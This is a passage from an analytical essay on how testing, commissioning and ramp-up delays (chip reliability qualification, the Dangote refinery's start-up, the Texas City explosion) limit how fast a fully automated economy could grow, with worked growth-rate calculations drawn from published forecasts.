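An error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy can nearly halve the estimated lifetime. Operating temperature matters just as much. For a chip that runs at 85°C, as a heavily loaded processor might, the acceleration factor at 0.7 eV is only about 10, and the same test represents little more than a year of use.

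A chip can wear out in several ways, each with its own activation energy. Current gradually moves the metal atoms in a wire until the wire breaks (*electromigration*). The thin insulation inside a transistor can fail (*dielectric breakdown*), and the voltage needed to switch the transistor can drift (*bias temperature instability*). If one of these had an activation energy of 0.4 eV, a test at 125°C would take about nine months to cover nine years of use.

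JEDEC expects chipmakers to have separate wear-out data for each new process, often from tests on wafers, and lets them reuse the data for later products. To measure an activation energy, engineers generally have to run parts to failure at several temperatures, and the coolest tests take longest. A better reasoner might need fewer of these tests, though a new material would still need some.

### What 231 chips without a failure prove

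If chips fail at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that *n* chips all survive *t* hours is exp(−*λnt*). Engineers commonly quote the rate at which this chance is 40%, and call it an upper limit with 60% confidence. Since exp(−0.92) is about 0.4, the limit is

*λ* = 0.92 / (231 × 1,000 × 78) ≈ 51 failures per billion hours

At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would lose about 45 a year. For 90% confidence, 2.3 replaces 0.92 and the limit rises to 128 failures per billion hours. The true rate may be far lower, but a test without failures can't show how much lower. NIST points out that precision depends on the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

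For random failures, only the number of chips multiplied by the hours of testing matters. A company could test 2,310 chips for 100 hours, instead of 231 for 1,000, and get the same upper limit on the failure rate in about four days. This would require ten times as many chips and sockets, which companies in an automated economy might well be willing to provide.

Wear-out is different because an old chip is more likely to fail than a young one. In a common model, the Weibull distribution, the chance that a chip has failed by age *t* is 1 − exp[−(*t*/*η*)^*β*], where *η* sets the timescale. The shape parameter *β* is below 1 if the failure rate falls with age, 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. The table shows how many chips would have to survive shorter tests to give the same assurance as 231 chips surviving the full test. The values of *β* for early failures and wear-out are illustrative.

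| Type of failure | Shape *β* | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 231 | 327 | 730 |
| Random | 1 | 231 | 462 | 2,310 |
| Wear-out | 3 | 231 | 1,848 | 231,000 |

Even testing 231,000 chips would be enough only if the engineers had assumed the right shape for the curve of failure rate over time. A 100-hour test covers less than a year of use, so if wires break only after a hole has been growing in them for five years, every chip will pass.

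### Why more heat stops working

By the Arrhenius equation, a test at 175°C needs only 103 hours to cover the same nine years, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. But heat speeds up processes with higher activation energies much more. For example, a reaction with an activation energy of 1.5 eV might take 10,000 years to destroy a chip at 55°C, so no customer would ever see the failure. The same reaction would take about 7,800 hours at 125°C, so the chip would pass the standard test. At 175°C it would take 59 hours, so the chip would fail the 103-hour test.

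Too much heat can also make test results misleading. JEDEC warns that very hot storage tests can create voids where two metals meet, because atoms of one metal move into the other faster than atoms move back. A chip could then fail for a reason that never occurs in use. JEDEC also warns that heat above 180°C can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress slowly opens gaps in the wiring, so a chip could pass the test despite a fault that occurs in use.

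Raising the voltage is often more effective. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this speeds up failure by the ratio of the test voltage to the normal voltage, raised to the power *N*, where *N* is between 20 and 40 for most defects. Raising the voltage by a third therefore speeds up failure by a factor of somewhere between 300 and 90,000. JEDEC allows higher voltages to shorten tests, but engineers must know *N* for a given defect to work out how many years of use a test represents. Extra voltage is also much less effective at revealing gaps in the wiring, which heat exposes better. A company that understood every important way its chips can fail could design a short, harsh test for each one. AI could help design these tests, and I doubt that 1,000 hours is a fixed physical minimum.

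### Predicting lifetime from early data

Engineers can also stop a test early and predict how it would have ended. The best-known example is a battery study, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020), which looked for ten-minute charging methods that maximize battery life. The team had 224 methods to compare and could test 48 batteries at once, and each battery took about 40 days to fail. Testing every method three times would have taken 14 rounds, or 560 days.

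The team instead stopped testing each battery after 100 charging cycles, which took four days, and used a model to predict its lifetime from small changes in voltage and capacity. Bayesian optimisation then chose which methods to try next. The search took four rounds, or 16 days. Shorter tests made it 10 times faster and fewer rounds made it another 3.5 times faster, or 35 times faster overall.

Those 16 days don't include the time already spent running 41 batteries to failure for training data. Without that data, the team would probably have needed about 40 more days. Afterwards, the team ran 45 batteries to failure to check nine of the methods. The model had ranked the methods largely correctly, but its predicted lifetimes were somewhat off, probably because the batteries had spent different lengths of time in storage.

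A harder test is to predict the life of a design unlike those in the training data. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system only on published data from small cylindrical batteries, then applied it to 123 large flat batteries of eight types made by Farasis. The small batteries mostly lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, but most of the large ones eventually began to fade faster.

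The system used the first 50 cycles to estimate 14 physical properties of each battery, such as how easily lithium moves through its electrodes, and predicted its lifetime from those. It needed test data from only about half of the batteries, and its predictions of average lifetime were off by 7.2%. The researchers estimate that this would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33. Farasis had already measured the lifetimes of these batteries, so no product decision depended on the predictions. The errors were also larger for groups of batteries with no test data, typically 142 cycles compared with 56 for the rest.

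University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026) suggests that the tool may eventually need no new experiments. However, *Accelerating the Battery Revolution* (2026), a review, finds that AI is still limited at forecasting reliability across the whole manufacturing process, partly because good data are scarce and models transfer poorly to new settings.

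Much of the recent work on chips relies on simulation. *SMART* (2026) describes an earlier model that was trained on simulated data and predicted transistor ageing with up to 98% accuracy. The model saves a lot of computing but, like a virtual twin, will miss whatever the simulation leaves out.

In *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) had an algorithm choose the voltage, current and temperature for each step of a simulated lifetime test. The algorithm had to make a transistor's switching voltage drift far enough to measure the ageing, without first destroying the chip through electromigration or dielectric breakdown. Its success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 attempts to 54% in the last 500. In a separate set of runs, allowing more time made no difference because the chips broke before time ran out.

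This study suggests that early prediction has limits. The researchers waited until the drift had reached about 45% of its eventual maximum, because earlier measurements leave too much doubt about the shape of the curve. The best test sequence had 119 steps of at least 50 hours each, or eight months or more in total. The algorithm made the tests more informative, but not shorter than the standard test.

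### When the way of failing is new

All these predictions assume that early measurements show some sign of the later failure. As a wire slowly thins, its resistance rises, so software can extrapolate from the early readings. But a solder joint that cracks after 3,000 rounds of heating and cooling may look perfect after 300.

This matters for AI chips, because their makers now combine several chips and stacks of memory in one package that can draw more than a kilowatt. Israni warns that the connections between the chips can degrade and that uneven heating strains the joints. Traditional tests of single chips miss such problems. Nobody has ten years of data on these packages, so a forecast of their lifetime must be based on the physics of the materials or on their resemblance to older products. A strong AI system might be very good at both kinds of forecast, but its users would have little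 evidence of that until some of the packages had aged.

When companies suspect a new kind of failure, JEDEC tells them to study how it responds to stress rather than apply its standard tests mechanically. This usually means causing the failure deliberately. A company can do this while it ramps up, by keeping some parts on test, predicting their condition a month ahead and checking each prediction at the end of the month. Several correct predictions in a row would be a good reason to trust the next one, but they would not rule out a new failure in year six.

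Customers may take longer to persuade than engineers. The 2018 edition of JEDEC's qualification standard lets a company qualify a chip by running the tests, by supplying equivalent data from a larger sample or by using data from related products. It doesn't list a machine-learning forecast as a substitute, although suppliers and customers can agree on their own sampling plans. NXP needed several years and a large amount of data to convince carmakers that its tests on wafers could replace most burn-in. It now has field data from hundreds of millions of chips to support this. Yet a manager at Amkor, which packages and tests chips for other companies, told Semiconductor Engineering that the technology had existed for years but few customers were moving to it.

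Data-centre operators may accept less proof of reliability than carmakers, since they can monitor their chips and replace the ones that fail. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) reviews software that predicts ageing in a chip in use and reduces the strain on it. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) says that significant numbers of defective chips already pass factory tests, and proposes using AI to find the machines that contain them. An operator with such a system and enough spare servers could start using a new chip before its 1,000-hour test finished.

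## Starting a refinery: the Dangote plant and the safe operating envelope

A refinery's operators can't run their plant until it fails, as chipmakers can with sample chips, because they have only one and it is full of hot, flammable liquid. They have to find its limits without exceeding them, so they start it slowly and keep it within its safe operating envelope, the conditions it can withstand. But caution explains only part of a slow ramp-up. Nigeria's Dangote refinery, near Lagos, took 25 months to get from its first fuels to its design capacity of 650,000 barrels of crude oil a day (b/d). In February 2026, after a two-week shutdown, its operators brought the main unit from zero to more than 80% of that rate in three days.

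### From completion to full output

A refinery first heats crude oil in a *distillation unit*, which separates it by boiling point into naphtha, jet fuel, diesel and a heavy residue. Dangote has one such unit, the largest in the world. A *catalytic cracker* then breaks the residue into lighter molecules and makes most of the gasoline.

| When | What happened | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Company announced mechanical completion | None |
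| October 2022 to September 2023 | Crews tested equipment | Planned testing, perhaps unfinished construction |
| September to 12 December 2023 | Plant waited for its first crude | Crude supply |
| 12 January 2024 | Company announced first diesel and jet fuel | None |
| January to September 2024 | Operators prepared the cracker | Planned commissioning |
| April to May 2025 | Cracker off for four weeks | Equipment fault, diagnosis and repair |
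| August to early October 2025 | Cracker off for about two months, with at most a short restart | Planned repair, then an equipment fault |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Cracker off for about ten weeks, distillation unit for two | Planned repair and testing |
| February 2026 | Distillation unit reached 650,000 b/d | None |
| May to June 2026 | Cracker ran about a third below capacity | Cause not public |
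| June 2026 | Distillation unit ran at 700,000 b/d in a test | None |
| July 2026 | Both units ran at about half rate | Equipment fault and repair |
| August 2026 | Refinery averaged 736,470 b/d | None |

The company told Nigerian media in October 2022 that the plant was 100% mechanically complete, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Nigerian grassroots integrated complex to start first-half 2023* (2023). Nigeria's president opened it in May 2023. An analyst quoted in Engineering News' *Seven years late, Nigeria's mega oil refinery opens with a whimper* called the opening symbolic and correctly expected no meaningful production for at least six months.

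In September 2023 Devakumar Edwin, the executive in charge of the project, told S&P Global (2023) that the plant was ready and lacked only crude, because the state oil company had promised its oil to other buyers. The first cargo arrived on 12 December, according to S&P Global's *Nigeria's long-awaited Dangote refinery starts diesel, jet fuel output* (2024). If Edwin was right, the wait for crude delayed the plant by about three months. But BusinessDay that year reported an unnamed source's claim that some equipment had not arrived and that nobody had yet done an integrity test. In that case, earlier crude would have saved little time. The company does not seem to have published the test records that would settle the question.

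S&P Global's analysts expected the refinery to reach full output by mid-2025, while RBN Energy's *Almost There* forecast a fifth of capacity in 2024, another half in 2025 and the rest in 2026, partly because the operators lacked experience. RBN's forecast was close. Repeated cracker outages held the refinery to around 450,000 b/d, or 69% of capacity, until it reached 650,000 b/d in February 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

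### Why the cracker kept stopping

In the cracker, the oil residue meets a hot catalyst powder and breaks up within seconds. Carbon builds up on the powder, which then flows to a second vessel. There, air burns the carbon off at about 700°C and reheats the powder for reuse. Hundreds of tonnes of powder circulate at high speed, wearing away metal.

Tracey-Cook and Norways (2025) report that Dangote's operators started the cracker in September 2024, sooner than most analysts had forecast. It had reached 70% of capacity when they shut it down the following April. In S&P Global's *Nigeria's Dangote refinery blames 'design issues' for RFCC outage* (2025), an executive says of the remaining problems, "The real picture can be seen only when we open the equipment". A lack of information caused this delay, but getting that information took physical work. Workers have to stop the oil, let the vessels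 cool and clear out the powder before anyone can look inside. They then have to repeat most of the start-up.

The cracker needed further repairs in August 2025. The industry monitor IIR Energy said it had been off since about 29 August after catalyst leaks, and could stay off for two to three months (TimesLIVE, 2025). A company spokesman called the report fake (bne IntelliNews, *Nigeria's Dangote refinery says it will not shut petrol unit*, 2025). The cracker restarted around 7 October, after nearly six weeks. The founder, Aliko Dangote, says the company has solved most of the problems but wants to shut the unit for another month (S&P Global, *Dangote founder aims to clone refinery to secure global lead*, 2025).

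That shutdown began on 8 December and should have taken 50 days, according to Reuters' *Nigeria's Dangote oil refinery says fuel supply intact amid maintenance* (2026). But test runs were not due to start until mid-February, about three weeks after the shutdown should have ended. The outages from April 2025 on add up to about 22 weeks, or roughly 30% of the time between the cracker's first start and February 2026.

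Nobody outside the company knows how those weeks divide between finding faults, waiting for parts and making repairs, and the company hasn't explained its "design issues". The refinery's output is also disputed. An executive claimed more than 30 million litres of gasoline a day in January 2025, while Norways and Tracey-Cook (2025) give the regulator's average for 2025 as 18 million, about half of the planned 35 million. Gasoline sales don't reliably show how well the cracker runs, because the refinery blends in imported components.

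Problems continued after the distillation unit reached full capacity. Kpler's *Dangote Refinery* attributes the July 2026 slowdown to a flue gas steam generator, a boiler that recovers heat from exhaust gas. Kpler's market analysts also report that the cracker and surrounding equipment have repeatedly needed maintenance after running for 6 to 10 weeks.

The allAfrica article *Nigeria* (2026) instead attributes August's recovery to better supplies of Nigerian crude, which rose 16.75% to 683,000 b/d. This implies deliveries of about 585,000 b/d in July, more than the 497,000 b/d the refinery processed. The boiler therefore explains July's low output better than a shortage of crude does. Supply may matter more later because, according to allAfrica, the company plans to double its capacity and warns in its share prospectus that it depends on a continuous flow of crude.

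### A cautious start, step by step

The table gives rough durations for the first start of one large refinery unit. Some steps can overlap.

| Step | Typical duration | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | 1–2 weeks | People have to inspect the unit and fix what they find |
| Leak tests | 3–10 days | A small leak lowers the pressure of a large volume slowly |
| Drying | 2–7 days | Water has to leave linings and low points |
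| Catalyst preparation | 1–5 days | Some catalysts react and give off heat |
| Heating | 1–3 days | Uneven heating strains thick metal |
| Raising the load | 3–14 days | Flows and temperatures have to settle after each change |
| Performance test | About 3 days | Averages and slow faults take time to appear |

The total is three to eight weeks. Units also have to start in order. A cracker, for example, needs residue from the distillation unit. Starting four groups of units one at a time would take about 11 to 32 weeks. Dangote took eight months, or about 35 weeks, to get from its first diesel to its first gasoline, so ordinary commissioning could explain most of that time, but not the 17 months that followed.

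US law requires a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter a new plant. Engineers compare the pipes and valves with the drawings and check that operators have procedures and training. Crews then fill the equipment with nitrogen to drive out the air, and watch the pressure for leaks. Gas at 27°C loses 1% of its pressure if it cools by 3°C, so on a cold evening a vessel with no leak can seem to have one. Crews can rule this out with a few thermometers, but a real leak may still take hours to detect.

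Next, the crews dry any heat-resistant linings, for the same reason as in a furnace, and drain water from every low point. Water that meets hot oil turns to steam and expands to as much as 1,700 times its volume, which can wreck the inside of a tower.

At startup, cracking catalyst mainly needs to be heated and circulated, but catalysts that remove sulphur from fuel usually arrive as metal oxides, which operators convert to sulphides using hydrogen and a sulphur compound. They typically hold the temperature near 230°C until sulphur reaches the far end of the reactor, because hotter hydrogen could turn the oxides into inactive metal. They also add the sulphur gradually because the reaction gives off heat.

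Thick steel limits how fast operators can heat a reactor. If the inside of a wall heats up steadily and the outside is insulated, the temperature difference across the wall settles at about

difference = heating rate × thickness² / (2 × thermal diffusivity)

Thermal diffusivity measures how fast heat spreads through a material, and for this kind of steel it is about 10 mm² per second. When the steel is heated at 50°C an hour, the inner face is 7°C hotter than the outer face in a wall 100 mm thick, and 43°C hotter in one 250 mm thick, as in some high-pressure reactors. The cooler part of the wall keeps the inner face from expanding freely, which in the thicker wall adds about 100 megapascals to the stress from internal pressure. Some steels are also brittle when cold, so operators have to warm them before raising the pressure.

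Operators then raise the flow of oil in stages and check product samples along the way. According to Argus' *Dangote CDU restarts, test runs on RFCC due next week* (2026), Dangote's distillation unit received 170,000 barrels on 8 February (26% of its original capacity), 450,000 the next day (69%) and 537,000 the day after (83%). The unit had already run for two years, so this restart skipped most of the first-time steps, but it suggests that raising the load takes days if nothing is wrong.

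The last step is to run the unit at its target rate for long enough to measure what it makes and consumes. Dangote began a 72-hour series of tests after the February maintenance, according to a company statement on allAfrica.

LNG Canada, a plant in British Columbia that liquefies natural gas at about −162°C, has to be cooled as carefully as a refinery is heated. Its operators first had to dry the equipment, because water would freeze and block it, and then cool it slowly so that the shrinking metal did not strain the joints. They imported a cargo of liquefied gas in spring 2025 for the cooling and shipped their own first cargo at the end of June. According to press reports in July, the first of the plant's two production lines was running at less than half of capacity because of problems with a gas turbine and refrigerant equipment. The second line started in November. As at Dangote, equipment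 faults seem to have held back output more than the slow temperature changes did.

### Texas City: when the gauge is wrong

Operators can leave the safe operating envelope without knowing it. On 23 March 2005, a start-up at BP's Texas City refinery led to an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance when they overfilled a tower, according to an Aalto University case summary based on the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation.

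The tower was 170 feet (52 m) tall and normally held about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. Its level gauge was built to measure only up to 10 feet. According to Video Highlight's *CSB Safety Video*, operators began filling the tower at about 2 a.m. One high-level alarm went off, but a second, independent one failed. The operators stopped filling at 3.30 a.m.

The day shift resumed the startup at about 10 a.m. and began heating the liquid. The procedure called for sending liquid to storage, but the shift left the outlet valve closed for about three hours. The board found that the level rose to about 158 feet while the display showed less than 10 feet and falling slowly. The gauge measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a metal float. Once liquid covered the float, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, so the reading fell as the liquid warmed and expanded.

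When the operators finally opened the outlet, the hot liquid leaving the tower heated the liquid coming in, and the tower boiled over. Safety valves sent the overflow to a drum with an open stack, and CSB, the safety board, says it shot out of the top like a geyser. BP's investigators thought a running vehicle engine had probably ignited the vapour, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*.

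A simple calculation would have revealed the problem. The tower was 12.5 feet wide and received about 20,000 barrels a day. With the outlet closed, the level had to rise by about 38 feet an hour. Even if a meter had wrongly shown 5,000 barrels a day leaving, the calculated rise would still have been almost 29 feet an hour, which contradicted the falling gauge. Software could have run this calculation continuously, stopped the flow and shown the operators why.

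Going more slowly would have given people more time to notice the problem, but a wider margin on the gauge would not have helped, because the reading was false. The refinery also lacked more than information. The board found abnormally high levels and pressures in most of 17 earlier start-ups of the same tower. Operators often overfilled it on purpose, because too little liquid could damage the furnace, and they had done so without serious consequences. A refinery that tolerates this needs automatic shutdowns and managers who enforce the limits, as well as better gauges.

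### Stress limits and safety margins

The strength of steel sets a limit on safe operation. Operators stay some distance from that limit because they don't know exactly how close they are. Better knowledge can reduce this margin, but it can't change the limit.

Suppose the 250 mm wall can safely withstand a temperature difference of 45°C, and engineers aim to stay three standard deviations below that. The table shows how long it would take them to heat the reactor by 400°C, depending on how well they know the real difference.

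| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Target difference | Heating rate | Time to heat by 400°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 27°C | 31°C an hour | 13 hours |
| 2°C | 39°C | 45°C an hour | 9 hours |
| None | 45°C | 52°C an hour | 8 hours |

Perfect knowledge would save about five hours in this example, and the first set of better sensors would save most of that. Over ten outages, each followed by a heat-up, an operator with perfect knowledge would save about two days. Dangote lost 22 weeks to the cracker's outages, so even much faster heat-ups would hardly have changed the ramp-up.

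### What better models, sensors and practice could save

Foreseeing faults could save much more time. If Dangote's engineers had known about every weak part of the cracker in April 2025 and had the spares ready, one ten-week shutdown might have replaced all the outages up to February 2026, saving about 12 weeks. Better sensors could help by revealing hot spots where a lining has failed, or catalyst powder in the exhaust gas, before anyone opens the vessel. Engineers could then order parts earlier, which matters because parts and fresh catalyst take a long time to arrive, as a trader told S&P Global.

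More data might not have been enough to prevent the outages. Oil & Gas Journal's 2023 article lists a modern control system, emergency shutdown systems and software for collecting and analysing data in real time among the refinery's equipment. The cracker was also built to a design from Honeywell UOP, an established licensor. The sensors may have been in the wrong places, staff may have failed to read them correctly, or the faults may have been in details that the designers had not modelled. An AI system could help with all three problems, but the company has published too little to show which was the main one.

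Operators can also practise on a simulator, which connects a software model of the whole plant to a copy of the control room. They can rehearse a pump failure or a false gauge reading many times in a day, whereas a real refinery may restart a given unit only every few years. A simulator would not have prepared operators for the Texas City accident unless it included faulty gauges.

There seem to be few measurements of how much time simulators save during a first start-up. The best evidence on operators' performance comes from a related experiment at Nova Chemicals, which compared operators from two similar plants on simulated faults. Those with redesigned displays dealt with the faults about 40% faster and solved 96% of them, compared with 70% for the other group. The displays made faults easier to see, so part of the gain came from presenting existing data better. However, these were experienced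 operators at established plants, and responding to faults faster does not necessarily shorten a ramp-up.

Dangote's expansion will be a better test of how far knowledge speeds up a new plant's ramp-up. The company plans to add a second set of units by 2029 or 2030. Its chief executive, David Bird, told S&P Global that this would be "ruthless replication of the existing plant", partly to save engineering time. Like Intel's engineers, Dangote's will be copying something that works, as long as they copy the repaired cracker rather than the original design. If the second cracker runs steadily within a few months of starting, most of the first one's trouble probably came from missing knowledge. The comparison won't be exact, because Bird also expects to use different catalysts, and the operators will have several more years of experience.

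### Why operators still have to approach the limit

A plant's design capacity is a prediction. In a distillation tower, vapour rises through trays of liquid. If it rises too fast, it stops the liquid from draining, the trays fill and the tower no longer separates the oil properly. Engineers can estimate the flow at which this happens, but it also depends on foam, dirt and small differences between the installed trays and their design. Operators find the real limit by raising the flow a little at a time and watching for a jump in the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the tower.

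The Dangote refinery's highest rate up to 20 January 2026 was 570,000 b/d, according to an internal document seen by Argus. Work the following month raised the distillation unit's capacity to 700,000 b/d, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Dangote refinery boosts Nigeria's petroleum product exports*. In June the companies that license the refinery's processes tested it at that rate, allAfrica reports, and in August the refinery averaged 5% above it. Nobody could have been sure in January that the refinery could run that far above 700,000 b/d, when the unit had never exceeded 570,000 b/d.

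A good model lets operators take larger steps. If they go from 50% to 100% of capacity in steps of 5 percentage points and wait 12 hours after each, they need five days. With steps of 12.5 points, they need two days. They should still take smaller steps near full capacity, where an error in the model could do damage.

Some limits depend on time as well as flow. The June test showed that the distillation unit could process 700,000 b/d, but in July a boiler fault halved its rate. A 72-hour test of the cracker can't show whether a repair has cured a fault that takes 6 to 10 weeks to appear. If engineers need three attempts to fix such a fault, they will spend 18 to 30 weeks just running the unit to check the repairs. Better diagnosis could reduce the three attempts to one, and wear sensors might reveal a bad repair after a week or two. Confirming a good repair would still take at least six weeks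 of running, though the refinery could sell gasoline throughout.

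## What start-up delays do to forecasts of explosive growth

A plant that starts six months late loses six months of output. An economy that reinvests most of its output also loses the factories it would have built with it. Start-up delays therefore matter more the faster an economy grows, and forecasters expect a fully automated economy to grow very fast.

### Two forecasts of yearly doubling

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI and robots do all the work of making more robots. With today's physical technology, they expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first.

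Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure in two ways. US manufacturers' output in 2022 was worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests that physical capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because AI would run the factories better and through the night. Their other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because somebody has to build factories for all the new robots, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Both estimates are rough, and elsewhere in the same appendix they put the first real doublings at "a few years". They assume that the time needed to build a factory slows growth only slightly, and they don't discuss the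 ramp-up that follows.

Binder's more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), combines US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and machines each industry owns. It uses these to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. If factories ran day and night and robots cost $30,000 each, the economy could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.79 per year. Output growing at a steady rate *g* doubles in 0.69/*g* years, which here is ten and a half months. Costlier mining and energy, together with construction delays, lengthen the doubling time to about 14 months. If people also consume a substantial share of the output, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years.

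Both forecasts assume full automation, meaning that no step between the mine and the finished factory, including commissioning, depends on the number of human workers. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The yearly doubling also applies to an economy already reorganized for growth, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of today's 1%.

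### How a delay slows compound growth

Suppose that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and that the economy reinvests all of it. Without delays, the economy grows at the rate *a*. Now suppose that new capital becomes useful only after a delay of *τ* years. The capital entering service today then comes from what the economy produced *τ* years ago, when it was smaller:

capital added per year = *a* × capital *τ* years ago

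If the economy grows steadily at the rate *g*, its capital *τ* years ago was e^(−*gτ*) times today's. Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

*g* = *a*·e^(−*gτ*)

Since *g* appears on both sides, one solves the equation by trial. With *a* = 0.8 and a delay of one year, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.485 on the right-hand side, so the guess is slightly too high. A guess of 0.49 gives 0.49, so *g* is about 0.49.

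| Delay | Growth rate if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if *a* = 2 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 2.00 | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.60 | 14 months |

The faster economy loses a larger share of its growth rate because it grows more before its new capital comes into use. During a one-year delay, the slower economy grows 1.6-fold and the faster one 2.3-fold. The equation divides *a* by these factors, which cuts the growth rate by 39% in the slower economy and 57% in the faster one. The faster economy then grows only slightly faster than the slower one would with no delay.

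Better machines therefore add less and less to growth unless delays shrink too. Doubling *a* from 2 to 4 with a one-year delay raises the growth rate only from 0.85 to 1.20. In the later stages of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast, robots double in days or weeks. If robots doubled every week despite a three-month start-up delay, the economy would double 13 times during the delay, and each machine would have to produce its own value in new machines in under two minutes. Weekly doubling is possible only if plants start up within days, perhaps because the machines are tiny and simple to install.

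Delays are much less of a threat to explosive growth as such. If explosive growth means about 30% a year, the continuously compounded rate has to be at least 0.26. With *a* = 0.8, the average delay would have to exceed four years to push growth below that. But if the economy reinvested only half its output, so that *a* was effectively 0.4, a delay of about 19 months would be enough.

### Why a month after completion costs more

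The delay in this equation is the average time a unit of capital waits before it is useful. This is shorter than the time from groundbreaking to full output, because builders don't buy everything on the first day. If they spend evenly over a year, the first materials wait 12 months and the last hardly at all, for an average of six months. Binder uses the same reasoning to halve construction times.

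A delay after completion ties up the plant's full cost rather than half of it, because the owner has already paid for the whole plant and all of it sits idle. Suppose a builder spends $100 million a month for 12 months. Spreading the same work over 13 months ties up an average of $600 million for an extra month, while leaving the finished plant idle for a month ties up the full $1.2 billion.

Idle time also reduces the growth rate about twice as much as the same amount of extra construction time. With *a* = 0.8 and one year of construction, which means an average delay of six months, the economy grows at 0.59. Adding six months of construction reduces this to 0.54, while adding six idle months after completion reduces it to 0.49.

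A month's delay at any stage postpones a plant owner's revenue by a month. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* estimates that revenue at $29 million a day for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, or about $870 million a month. The timing of the delay matters more to the economy as a whole than to the owner, because other builders can use a project's steel and machines if it stalls before groundbreaking, but not once the plant is complete.

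A plant that is ramping up isn't completely idle, though. If its output rises in a straight line from nothing to the planned level, it loses half the output of that period. A rough formula for the average delay is therefore

average delay ≈ ½ × construction time + idle time after completion + ½ × ramp-up time

The Dangote refinery took 25 months to go from its first fuels to full output, and lost less than half of its potential production in that time. If it had run at 69% of capacity throughout, it would have lost the equivalent of about eight months of full production. In a chip factory, idle time after completion matters even more relative to construction time, because most of the money goes on machines that arrive near the end of construction.

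### Binder's lag tables

Binder's first model has one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. The table shows the resulting growth rates, starting from 0.79 without delays.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 year | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
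| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The one-line equation agrees well with this much larger model. For a six-month delay on everything, it gives 0.59 where the table has 0.58.

Binder considers lags of a few weeks to a few months realistic for equipment, including transport, installation and commissioning. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could routinely finish a factory in three to six months. The main weakness is that Binder counts commissioning only in the equipment lag. A refinery that can't start leaves its buildings idle as well as its machines, so a start-up delay belongs in the lag for buildings too. A six-month lag on equipment alone reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.64, and a six-month lag on both reduces it to 0.58.

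The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. Without start-up delays, energy output first doubles 2.4 years after full automation. An average delay of about four to six months raises this to about four years, and a one-year delay raises it to 5.6 years.

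Each year of lag adds about three years to the first doubling, probably because several rounds of building have to follow one another. The economy needs more machine factories before it can equip more steelworks, and more of both before it can build many more power plants. Later doublings come faster. If the economy reinvests half its output and the lag is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

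Some features of this model make the transition look slower than it would be. It starts with no plants under construction, so nothing new opens during the first lag, whereas a real economy always has some projects nearly finished. Binder also notes that companies may have built a good deal of automated industry before full automation arrives. But early lags may be longer than later ones, because people and machines will still be learning to build in new ways. The model leaves out this effect, which would make start-up delays longest at the stage when each year of lag slows growth most.

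### Nineteen industries with a start-up delay

In the third part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own construction time and adds a separate start-up delay for 19 of them, mainly in metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement, chipmaking, aircraft and electric power. The start-up delay applies to all the capital an industry buys, which corrects the main weakness of the first model. The delays lower growth by about 14%, from 0.79 to 0.68 per year.

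Binder probably applies start-up delays to too few industries. In the model, nearly 380 others, including most machinery makers, reach full output as soon as their buildings and equipment are in place. But the disk-drive maker that Bohn and colleagues followed had to raise its yield while output grew, and the computer manufacturer's two circuit-board machines surprised their users 22 times. Assembly plants generally start faster than refineries, but machinery would be a sixth of the growing economy, so even a delay of a month or two in machinery plants would matter.

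Binder assumes that advanced AI would cut the start-up delay to roughly a third of its length in the industries that have one. The table applies the delay equation to a nine-month delay on all new capital.

| Compression | Remaining delay | Doubling time if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 15.5 months | 8.6 months |
| Twofold | 4.5 months | 13.2 months | 6.6 months |
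| Threefold | 3 months | 12.3 months | 5.9 months |
| Tenfold | 0.9 months | 11.0 months | 4.7 months |

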